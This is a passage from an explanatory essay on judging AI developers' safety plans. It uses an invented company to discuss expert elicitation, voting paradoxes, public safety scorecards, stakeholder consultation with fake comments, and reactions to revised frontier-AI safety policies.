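The answers would arrive within months, and nobody could look them up beforehand. Larkfield's staff should not take part, however, because they might have seen early results. All four questions ask for a quantity, which matters because the classical model works poorly for simple yes-or-no probabilities. The question about success would therefore have to ask, as it did earlier, how many people in 1,000 would succeed.

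The choice of seed questions can decide which experts get the most weight. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* reviews predictions that 169 specialists and superforecasters made in 2022. On four measures of AI progress, the specialists had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 25 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the superforecasters. But the superforecasters came closer on the price of clean hydrogen and the amount of carbon dioxide captured from the air. Using only AI benchmarks as seed questions would therefore favour the specialists, while using only climate technology would favour the superforecasters.

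It is also doubtful that skill on such questions carries over to forecasting catastrophes. The same tournament asked for estimates of long-term threats to humanity, and these were almost uncorrelated with forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions that had been settled. This doesn't prove that such skill is useless for long-term questions, but it gives an organiser little basis for deciding whose estimate of a catastrophe to believe.

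Seed questions about other rare events wouldn't help much, because probably none of the events on a short list would happen even if the more worried experts were right. Seed questions can show which experts understand the filter and give honest ranges, but not which are right about how many people will try to start an outbreak.

Larkfield's organiser should probably use equal weights for the main result. If the panel has 15 good seed questions, the organiser could also calculate performance-weighted answers to questions about the model and the filter, and publish them alongside the equal-weighted ones. A large gap between the two would be a reason to find out what the better-scoring experts know.

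### When every claim passes and the plan fails

Reviewers also vote, and votes on linked claims can produce a strange result, which philosophers call the discursive dilemma. Suppose Larkfield's conclusion that its model wouldn't help a real attacker needs three claims to be true, and three reviewers vote on each:

| Reviewer | The trial was large enough | The volunteers resemble attackers | Planning is the main obstacle | Accepts the conclusion? |
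|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Investigator of misuse | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Biologist | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Result | Passes 2–1 | Passes 2–1 | Passes 2–1 | Fails 0–3 |

Larkfield could truthfully announce that a majority of the reviewers upheld each claim in its argument, and a critic could reply, also truthfully, that every reviewer rejected the argument as a whole. The reviewers' judgements are consistent because a reviewer who thinks even one claim is false has reason to reject the conclusion. Longer arguments can produce even more lopsided results. With seven reviewers and seven claims, every claim could pass by six votes to one while all seven reviewers rejected the plan.

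In this example, the votes on the claims are less trustworthy because two non-specialists outvoted the specialist on each claim. The statistician, for instance, is most likely to know whether the trial was large enough. Review panels deliberately bring together people with different knowledge, so this could happen often.

The organiser can guard against it by having each reviewer vote privately on every claim and then on the conclusion, and by deciding beforehand that the vote on the conclusion determines the verdict. The review should include the full table of votes. If the two sets of votes conflict, the panel should meet again and hear each objection from the person who raised it. The statistician may persuade the others, or learn something about the trial and withdraw the objection.

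Asking for probabilities also helps, because a yes-or-no vote doesn't show how much doubt remains about the claims that pass. Suppose each reviewer gives a 40 per cent chance to the claim they doubt and 90 per cent to each of the other two. The average for every claim is 73 per cent, which looks like a pass. But if the claims are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.73³, or about 39 per cent. Each reviewer's own figures give 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 32 per cent. Both calculations put the conclusion below an even chance, which removes the contradiction.

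### Publishing the disagreement

A combined number can represent an opinion that nobody holds. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together two groups with opposing views. The worried group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent. The mean of those figures is about 10 per cent, and the geometric mean of odds is 1.7 per cent. A reader could mistake either for a moderate consensus.

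More discussion doesn't necessarily close such a gap. Neither group moved much towards the other during the project. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report the same result from the 2022 tournament. Specialists and superforecasters argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither side materially changed the other's views. Organisers who wait for agreement may never get it, and pressing for it may only make the minority keep quiet.

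Larkfield's review should therefore print all seven answers, without names if the reviewers prefer, beside the combined figure and the rule that produced it, so that readers can see how the decision depends on which reviewer is right. In testing, the filter missed 2 attempts in 100. At that rate, with twenty attempts a year, the risk stays within Larkfield's limit if either of the two most optimistic reviewers is right, but exceeds it if any of the other five is. Readers who saw only the median of 1 per cent would conclude that the filter is inadequate, without knowing that two of the seven estimates imply it is good enough.

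The review should also print each dissenter's reasons in their own words, along with the evidence that would change their mind. The reviewer who said 20 per cent had a particular laboratory kit in mind, which nobody outside the panel would learn about from a combined figure alone. If the review includes the dissent, Larkfield can buy the kit and test whether novices succeed with it.

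## Grading plans with public scorecards

Few developers have agreed to a review as thorough as Larkfield's. Outsiders have to judge the others mainly from what the companies publish, and they often present the results as a scorecard. The grades depend heavily on the standard used. On an early rubric from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, Anthropic scored 82 per cent and Amazon 58 per cent for how well their policies matched a list of best practices. SaferAI, the French nonprofit, later gave the same companies 34 and 18 per cent, largely because it compared them with industries such as nuclear power and aviation.

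SaferAI grades each framework against a fixed list of criteria. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for action on catastrophic risks, collects evidence on a wider range of safety practices and lets a panel of experts decide what matters most.

### SaferAI's fixed criteria

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria they derived from Campos and colleagues' work on risk tolerances and thresholds. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governance.

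A company can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent on each criterion. Zero means the framework never mentions the subject, and 50 means it covers the subject moderately well but leaves important gaps. Firm promises such as "we will" score higher than vague ones such as "we may consider".

One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance. Two more then checked every score for consistency between companies, and the team kept revising until few disagreements remained. For each of the 780 scores (12 companies times 65 criteria), they published their reasoning, quotations from the framework and suggestions for improvement, so anyone who disagrees with a score can look up the reason for it. However, because the team settled disagreements by discussion, the published scores don't show how often two people reading the same framework would score it differently.

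| Company | Governance | Treating risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
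| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |

The median score is 18 per cent. A company that copied its competitors' best passage on each criterion would score 54 per cent. (The study's abstract gives 51 per cent, apparently because it uses OpenAI's 28 per cent for analysing risks instead of the 39 per cent that the best passages would earn together.) This hypothetical company would score highest on governance, at 75 per cent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could copy the risk committees and auditors used in banking or nuclear power, whereas good methods for analysing AI risks may not exist yet.

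None of the twelve companies promised to let external evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression, so all scored zero on that criterion. Nine also scored zero on looking for kinds of risk not yet identified, and the other three scored at most 10 per cent.

### Commitments that weakened

Two companies revised their frameworks while the study was under way, and both lost marks on some criteria. xAI's February 2025 draft committed the company to having outside testers attack its safeguards. In the final version, published in August, xAI said only that it "may" give outside testers unredacted copies of its publications. It also dropped the draft's specific capability thresholds. Between the two versions, xAI had released Grok 4, whose hacking scores exceeded those thresholds.

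Google DeepMind's safety plan set one threshold at the point where a model substantially sped up AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. The next version referred only to "historical rates", without a number. It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function" and let the company justify a release by comparing its risk with that of competitors' models.

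Neither change proves that the company became less careful in practice, and some of the original commitments may have been poorly chosen. But Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the company was fixing poor commitments or backing away from good ones. Anthropic was more open about weakening its own policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. When Anthropic dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026, it published its reasons at length, so critics could respond to them.

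SaferAI's scores go out of date as companies revise their policies. The study assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which Anthropic has since replaced several times. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) covered a round of SaferAI's ratings in July 2025, and SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026. The table above is therefore better evidence of how the method works than of where the companies stand now.

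### The AI Safety Index

The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies, four of which have no safety framework. The institute gathers facts on 37 topics, called indicators, in six domains. One indicator is whether a company pays people who find flaws in its models. The evidence runs to 3 June 2026 and comes from public documents, news reports, safety tests and a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) answered the survey, but Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not.

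Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in each domain they covered. They had no fixed weights within a domain, so one expert could base a risk assessment grade mostly on a company's own tests and another mostly on outside testing. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averaged the experts' grades in each domain and then averaged the six domain scores. It published some of the experts' comments without names but kept their individual grades confidential.

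| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
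| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The weakest domain, with no grade above D+, was "existential safety", which means preparation for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities and might escape control. One expert called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". The experts also found that almost no company gets a genuinely independent review of its safety tests.

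### What small gaps mean

The index gives OpenAI a C in its table but a C+ in its text, both for a score of 2.28. The table is probably right, because all its other overall grades fit a rule that a score must reach a grade's numerical value to earn it, and a C+ needs 2.3. OpenAI had 2.31 and a C+ in the winter edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), so a fall of 0.03 probably lowered its grade to a C.

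A small change in grading can move a score that far. Suppose, as an invented example, that five experts graded every domain, so each company's score was the average of 30 grades. If one expert lowered OpenAI's grade by one step (0.3 points) in three domains, its score would fall by 0.9/30, or 0.03.

The gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is smaller still, at 0.01. Z.ai ranks higher even though its letter grade is worse in governance and no better in any other domain. This can happen because each letter covers a range of averages. Both companies have a D for information sharing, for example, but the experts' average could be 1.00 for one and 1.29 for the other. With 30 grades per company, one expert changing one grade by one step would erase the gap, so it is reasonable to treat the two companies as tied.

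SaferAI's percentages can be just as sensitive to scoring choices. Meta is one point ahead of Google DeepMind because the four groups count equally. If safeguards counted for 40 per cent and the other groups for 20 per cent each, DeepMind would lead by about 22 per cent to 21.

Larger gaps are more informative. In the index, Google DeepMind has a better letter grade than Meta in all six domains, so no choice of weights could put Meta ahead. Anyone using a scorecard can test its ranking in a few minutes by trying several reasonable sets of weights. If the order stays the same, it probably isn't just a result of how the scores were combined.

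### Fixed criteria and expert discretion

SaferAI's method makes it easy to see why a company lost marks, but it measures whether a framework contains a process, not whether the process is any good. A company can earn marks for defining a threshold that is far too high to catch a dangerous model in time. Experts with discretion can mark it down for that, and they can let one serious weakness dominate a grade. SaferAI gave OpenAI 90 per cent for having a Safety Advisory Group. On a separate criterion, it gave OpenAI 50 per cent for the group's power to challenge managers, because OpenAI's leaders can decide without it. An expert on the index's panel could reasonably decide that an advisory group is worth little if leaders can ignore it.

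When experts' individual grades are secret, readers can't tell what a published grade means. Suppose one expert gives Larkfield a B for risk assessment because it ran a trial with novices, and another gives it a D because no outsider checked the trial. The published grade would be a C, just as it would if both experts had thought Larkfield mediocre. Secrecy may help experts speak freely about companies they deal with, but the institute could publish the spread of grades without saying who gave which.

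Fixed criteria don't remove judgement either. A July 2025 sheet from the Future of Life Institute (2025) gives Meta 33 per cent and OpenAI 27 per cent for identifying risks, on criteria nearly identical to those in SaferAI's later study. In that study, Meta got 23 per cent and OpenAI 32. Stelling and colleagues mention only xAI and Google DeepMind revising their frameworks during the study, so some of this reversal may come from the scoring.

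Five companies appear on both scorecards. The index ranks their safety frameworks in the order Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. SaferAI's order is the same except that Meta is ahead of Google DeepMind. Both scorecards also find that companies lack independent oversight and rarely define measurable thresholds.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the institute's experts used SaferAI's list of topics for that domain and drew on evidence that SaferAI supplied. They chose the grades themselves, so agreement wasn't guaranteed, but a mistake in SaferAI's evidence could affect both results. AI Lab Watch, a tracker by Zach Stein-Perlman that also counts research and other practices, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent, according to Stelling and colleagues. Meta's relatively good result on SaferAI's scorecard seems to reflect the promises in its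 framework more than its wider record.

### Documents and practice

A scorecard can overrate a company that writes well and underrate a careful one that says little. Anthropic ranks first on both scorecards, but graders could not have learned from its published policy that its bioweapons filters were off for some exchanges with contractors. xAI committed in its framework to sharing test results, then released Grok 4 without the usual document describing them. The institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful.

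Stelling and colleagues reply that companies should write these practices down, because outsiders can't hold them to promises they never made. Wording can also have legal force, since California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. These are good reasons to grade frameworks, but they don't justify treating the grade as a measure of how safe a company is. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index avoids this confusion by openly grading disclosure. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives Anthropic a zero for the item on usage data in training, and the mark clearly concerns what the company disclosed. METR compares what the policies contain without grading them.

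Other scorecards test the models themselves. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to make each of four leading models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. A company can't improve that result by rewording a policy. But such tests don't show whether the board can stop a release, or what a model does inside the company before outsiders can test it.

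Mistral, which came last in the index, has a different complaint. It told Axios that the approach penalises open models, which customers run themselves and fit with their own safety controls (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). That is a fair objection for safeguards that only work on a company's own servers, but Mistral could still publish the safety framework it promised in Seoul. Whitehead's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026) reports that open models also did worst in a December comparison of how models behave as autonomous agents.

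### The publisher's own aims

The Future of Life Institute has long pressed for strong action on AI risk, and Axios notes that several of its experts share significant concerns about advanced AI. Companies also score higher on some indicators for agreeing or cooperating with the institute, such as by endorsing a 2025 statement that called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be made safe, or by answering the institute's survey. Another indicator, on companies' engagement with safety laws, depends partly on which laws the grader thinks are good.

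All three questions are in the information-sharing domain. Removing that domain would leave Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta in the same order at the top, so the ranking of the leaders doesn't depend on these questions.

The panel's views could have a larger effect on how low the grades are. An expert who thinks nobody should be building superintelligence will probably give every company a poor mark for existential safety, while one who thinks the danger is remote might give several of them a B. The experts' reservations about military work also lowered some marks for current harms. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* rightly warns that this is the panel's assessment, not evidence that military use alone makes a model unsafe. A sceptical reader can reject the C+ and still learn from the finding that outsiders tested OpenAI's model only after it had been widely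 used inside the company.

SaferAI discloses its own conflict of interest. It helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third in SaferAI's study, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. Readers therefore have more reason to check G42's scores than anyone else's, and they can do so using the published reasons. The conflict doesn't prove the scoring was biased, since people who know what a good framework should contain would probably help write a better one.

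### Writing to the criteria

G42's result also shows how a company can score well by addressing the criteria directly. It got 90 per cent for having a management committee on AI risk, while almost every other company got zero. If all 65 criteria counted equally, adding a paragraph to a plan that raised one score from zero to 90 per cent would add about 1.4 percentage points to the company's total. Twelve such paragraphs would take a company from the median of 18 per cent to about 35 per cent, slightly above Anthropic, without changing its models or safeguards.

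Scorecard publishers make it fairly easy for companies to raise their grades. SaferAI provides a suggestion for every score, and the Future of Life Institute lists ways for each company to raise its grade "with relatively modest effort". Companies with less dangerous models may find it especially easy to promise a lot. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues regard as leading in capability. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies outside the five may face less pressure to carry out what they write.

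It is better to make full marks depend on evidence than to hide the criteria, because companies need to know what to improve and critics need to be able to check the grades. Larkfield might get half marks for announcing a risk committee and the rest only after publishing the dates of the committee's meetings and an example of a decision the committee changed. Larkfield could still stage the meetings, but that would take more work than writing a paragraph, and more of its staff would know they were staged.

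### Whether companies change

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions" at companies. He pointed out that more than half now answer it, after little interest at first. But he is describing his own project, and answering the survey counts towards the grade. xAI did not submit a response, for the first time.

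The scores show little sign of general improvement across the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) and the winter and summer 2026 editions.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
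| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |

The institute has added indicators and changed its panel slightly, so small changes in scores mean little. Some large changes are also hard to interpret. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled and then more than halved within a year, which seems too erratic to reflect its safety practices alone.

Some individual practices have improved and others have worsened. In summer 2025, OpenAI was the only company that had published its whistleblowing policy, and a year later Anthropic had published one too. The index may have encouraged this, but so may new laws or Anthropic's own staff. The Future of Life Institute also praised Anthropic in 2025 for running the only trials of biological risk with human participants, which Larkfield's plan depends on. According to the 2026 edition, no company had run such a trial for its flagship model. Z.ai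 had indicated in the winter that it was developing a plan for existential risk, but it got an F for existential safety in the summer. While the institute was grading them, the four highest-scoring companies all weakened or dropped their promises to pause.

None of this rules out an effect, since the companies might have retreated further without outside scrutiny. SaferAI could test this more directly because it makes hundreds of separate suggestions. In its next round, it could send each company a random half of its new suggestions and hold back the rest for a year. If the companies adopted many more of the suggestions they had received, that would show the scorecard had some effect, at least on the text of the frameworks.

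## Collecting and weighing stakeholder criticism

Only specialists have judged Larkfield's plan so far. A stakeholder is anyone, expert or not, who is affected by a decision or has an interest in it. Larkfield's stakeholders include its customers, its staff, the hospitals that would treat the victims of an outbreak and, since an outbreak could spread anywhere, nearly everyone else. Most of their comments won't change the plan, but a few may contain something that no expert on the panel knew.

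### What outsiders can add

After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, radioactive caesium fell on the hills of Cumbria in northern England, and the government restricted sales of sheep. The sociologist Brian Wynne's *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992) describes how scientists penned some of the sheep on plots treated with a mineral, to test whether it would keep caesium out of the animals. Farmers, who knew much more about sheep than the scientists did, warned that hill sheep were used to roaming and would lose condition in pens, which would spoil the results. The scientists later abandoned the experiment.

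Larkfield's panel could make the same kind of mistake. Its biologist knows how hard each laboratory step is, but someone who runs a contract laboratory may know how easily a stranger can pay to have it done.

Stakeholders also notice harms that the experts weren't looking for. For example, a panel that studies pandemics could easily overlook that a filter keeps blocking a nurse's questions about infection control.

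Another question is how much risk to accept. Larkfield's limit is a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of an outbreak that kills at least 10,000 people, or an average of at least 10 deaths a year. Experts can calculate that average, but they can't determine from it whether the limit is acceptable. Many people would think a small chance of 10,000 deaths at once is much worse than ten separate accidents a year that each kill one person. They might also object that Larkfield gets the revenue while strangers bear most of the risk.

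*Understanding Risk*, a 1996 National Academies report for American government agencies, recommends an "analytic-deliberative process" for such decisions. Analysis means measurement and calculation, and deliberation means discussion among specialists, officials and the people affected. Its main point is that the two should inform each other throughout. Officials already used discussion to settle conflicts of values, but the National Academies thought officials had neglected its role in understanding the risk itself. Larkfield should therefore talk to stakeholders before it fixes the review's questions, while a nurse can still add wrongly blocked requests to the list.

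### When participation improves decisions

Three federal agencies asked whether public participation achieves anything. The National Research Council's *Public Participation in Environmental Assessment and Decision Making* (2008) concluded that participation, when done well, improves decisions and makes them more legitimate to the people they affect, so agencies are more likely to carry them out effectively. Good participation also leaves everyone involved better able to deal with the next decision.

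Consultation done badly can be worse than none. If an agency consults as a formality, or its decision-makers don't support the process, public distrust grows. According to FAS's *Public Participation in Environmental Decisionmaking*, the 2008 report says agencies need a "commitment to use the process to inform their actions" and calls the power to define the questions "critical". If Larkfield invited comments on the wording of its filter policy after it had decided to release the model, anyone who opposed the release would rightly feel cheated. Larkfield should say at the start which decisions are still open.

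This research is about the environment and may not carry over fully to AI. People who live beside a waste site know the site and have an obvious reason to attend a meeting. The potential victims of an AI-assisted outbreak are scattered across the world, and few of them have heard of Larkfield. An organiser will therefore have to seek out people with relevant knowledge.

### From a pile of comments to a better plan

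A workable procedure has five steps:

1. List the people whom the plan could harm or help, and contact those who are unlikely to hear about it.
2. Publish the draft and the evidence behind it, with enough time for people to read both.
3. Sort the comments by the claim they attack.
4. Answer each distinct argument once, however many people made it.
5. Publish a record of what changed, what didn't, and why.

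Suppose that 5,000 comments arrive on Larkfield's draft. A campaign group's supporters sent 4,600 copies of one letter, and the other 400 comments contain about thirty distinct arguments. Part of the published record might look like this (all of it invented):

| Argument | Comments | Claim it attacks | Larkfield's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody should run a 1 in 1,000 risk of a deadly outbreak | 4,600 | The risk limit is acceptable | Keeps the limit for now, publishes its reasons and refers the objection to its board |
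| The filter blocks nurses who ask about infection control | 120 | None, because the plan ignores this harm | Starts measuring how often the filter blocks harmless requests |
| Thirty novices in each group are too few | 15 | The trial would have detected dangerous help | Pays for a larger trial |
| A contract laboratory would do the hardest step for a stranger | 1 | The model would not help a real attacker | Withdraws the claim until it has tested this route |

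Only one person made the comment about contract laboratories, but it matters most to the plan's argument because it could overturn a claim the argument depends on. A thousand more copies of the campaign letter would not make its argument stronger.

The 4,600 people could reasonably reply that their objection is about values, and that numbers should count when the question is what the public will tolerate. But comments are a very poor measure of public opinion because people choose whether to send them. Suppose that, out of a million people, 900,000 mildly approve of Larkfield's plan and 100,000 strongly object. If 1 in 50 objectors writes in and 1 in 10,000 supporters does, Larkfield will receive 2,000 objections and 90 messages of support, so about 96 per cent of the comments will come from a tenth of the population.

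Larkfield could survey a random sample to find out what the public thinks. It could also convene a citizens' jury, a group chosen by lot that hears evidence from both sides for several days before giving an opinion. Neither would reach the owner of the contract laboratory, so Larkfield also needs the open consultation.

### Whose comments have an effect

Sending a comment is free, but writing a persuasive one often takes lawyers, engineers and time. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) covers more than 30 American federal rules and almost 1,700 comments on them. Businesses sent more than half of the comments. Agencies tended to move their final rules towards what business commenters wanted, but did not appear to do so for other commenters.

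This doesn't prove that the agencies were biased, since businesses knew what the rules would cost them and may have supplied better information. The rules were also mostly obscure, so the pattern may be weaker when the public is paying attention. An organiser should still expect developers to send the most polished criticism, and set aside some money to help others take part. For example, Larkfield could pay a nurses' association to test the filter for a week.

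Some commenters don't exist. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic over other traffic. The New York attorney general's office (2021) reported in *Fake Comments* that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

Broadband companies funded a campaign that produced about 8.5 million fake comments in favour of repealing net neutrality rules. The campaign hired marketing firms to sign up supporters with offers such as gift cards, but most of the firms fabricated consent and used real people's names. Investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud. A 19-year-old student used software to submit 7.7 million comments supporting net neutrality under invented names.

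In *Filtering Out the Bots*, Ryan Singel (2018) identified about 800,000 comments to the US Federal Communications Commission that were not copies or form letters, and more than 99 per cent of them opposed the repeal of net neutrality rules. The commission repealed the rules anyway. Even this filtered count covered only people who cared enough to write, and it could not show whether their arguments were right.

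Language models make fake comments harder to detect because each one can be worded differently. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, sent 1,001 computer-generated comments to a federal consultation on Idaho's health programme for people on low incomes. They made up more than half of the comments received. In a later test, people did no better than guessing when they tried to tell them from comments written by humans.

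A more recent case involved real people's names. In 2025 the air-quality regulator for the Los Angeles area received more than 20,000 comments opposing a proposal to cut pollution from gas heaters. The Los Angeles Times later reported that they had come through CiviClick, an advocacy platform that uses AI. When the regulator's staff contacted a small number of the people named as senders, at least three said they knew nothing about the messages. The board rejected the proposal by seven votes to five. Nobody knows whether the comments changed the result, but a board that treated them as a measure of local opinion would have relied on bad data.

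Sorting comments by argument removes most of the benefit of faking them, since a million copies count as one argument, but it doesn't help with invented facts. If AI wrote 120 different complaints from nurses, Larkfield might waste months on a problem that doesn't exist. The organiser should check the identity of commenters whose evidence depends on who they are, and try to reproduce the problem they report. An anonymous comment about the size of the trial doesn't need an identity check, because anyone can verify the statistics.

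### The drafting of the EU's code of practice

The largest public consultation on AI safety rules so far produced the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which tells developers how they can comply with the EU's AI Act. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations joined the opening meeting in September 2024. Thirteen independent experts led four working groups and wrote the text. They published drafts in November, December and March, took comments on each, and finished in July 2025, about ten weeks late.

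Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl (2025), complained in *Coded for Privileged Access* that the large AI developers had their own workshops with the experts, while civil society groups had far fewer chances to speak. The law allows some inequality, since it lets the EU's AI Office invite developers to take part in drawing up the code, while civil society "may support the process". There was also a practical reason to give developers more access, since they would have to carry out the measures and knew which ones were feasible. But participants who weren't in these workshops could not answer what the developers said there, and publishing the minutes would have fixed much of that problem.

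Some critics also objected to the content of the March draft, which moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the list of risks that developers must assess to those they could merely consider. Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, left the process that month because it thought the draft ignored threats to reliable information.

The companies had the opposite complaint. Meta refused to sign the finished code, saying it included measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

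Following particular objections from one draft to the next is a better test of whether a text is about right than checking whether both sides criticised it. Both sides would also have complained if the developers had won every important argument and still wanted more. Outsiders could see what had changed across the three drafts and the final version, but without a public table like Larkfield's, they often couldn't tell whose argument had led to a change.

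### The reaction to Anthropic's 2026 policy

Anthropic published its rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, on the day it took effect, so most outsiders could criticise it only once it was final. The biggest change was that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time.

Anthropic's main reason was the argument, described earlier, that a careful developer who stops alone may leave the world less safe. It also drew on two and a half years of using the old policy. It had hoped that it would be clear when a model crossed a danger threshold, and that this could persuade governments and rivals to act. Instead, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies didn't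 settle the matter, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time the studies finished.

Governments had also moved slowly, and some of the safeguards the old policy implied may be impossible for one company to implement. Anthropic cites a RAND report that says security able to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have formally kept the commitment by defining the future safeguards to be easy to meet, but thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

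GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, published one of the more careful responses. Its researchers worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because publishing a gloomy risk report would not cause the scandal that breaking an explicit promise to pause would have. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new risk reports. They thought Anthropic should press harder for regulation if the real problem was that no company could act alone.

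Many critics felt misled because they had understood the promise as binding. Some said a company hasn't committed to anything if it can rewrite the commitment when keeping it becomes inconvenient. The old policy did have an escape clause in a footnote. The clause first applied only to an "extreme emergency", but a later version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent protection. GovAI's researchers say Anthropic nevertheless gave the impression that the commitment was binding and failed to correct it.

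The researchers became more positive after studying Anthropic's policy closely. A company that expects to break a promise has a reason to avoid admitting that its model has crossed the threshold, so the old commitment could have made Anthropic's risk assessments less honest. The researchers decided it was better to drop such a promise openly than to keep it and find excuses. That is a good argument for admitting the problem, but it doesn't show that Anthropic needed to drop so much. The researchers themselves suggest less demanding commitments that Anthropic could have made alone, such as a minimum number of safety staff.

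Anthropic revised the policy four times over the next five months. Comparing the revisions with the criticisms gives a rough idea of which criticisms it acted on.

| Criticism | Change by July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic no longer promises to pause | Version 3.1 says more clearly that it may pause whenever it sees fit |
| The threshold for automated research is ambiguous | Versions 3.1 and 3.4 define it more precisely |
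| The company largely grades its own work | Version 3.2 lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review and approve the reviewers |
| It could promise more on its own, such as minimum safety staffing | No such promise |

Anthropic credits readers only for the two clarifications in version 3.1. One reader may have asked whether "doubling the rate of progress" meant doubling researchers' productivity, which the new text rules out. The company doesn't say whether critics influenced the later changes. None of the revisions restored the commitment to pause. A clarification can make a threshold harder to reach. Anthropic explains that under version 3.4, the threshold would not be met if AI tools were speeding up research dramatically but other factors were slowing it by as much.

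Criticism of Anthropic grew in the autumn. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a coalition organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety declared in November that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Days later, when the company's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to call for a ban on using AI models to build more capable successors.

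On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive explained the decision in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but says the field must slow down enough to get through the most dangerous period safely. He wants a law that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself.

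The delay is evidence against the harshest prediction, that Anthropic would never slow down alone. But it doesn't replace the old commitment, because Anthropic chose the delay's length and can end it at any time, and version 3.4 was still the current policy when Anthropic updated its policy page two days later. Amodei says no incident prompted the decision, and there is no way to tell how much the critics influenced it.

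### Staff as critics

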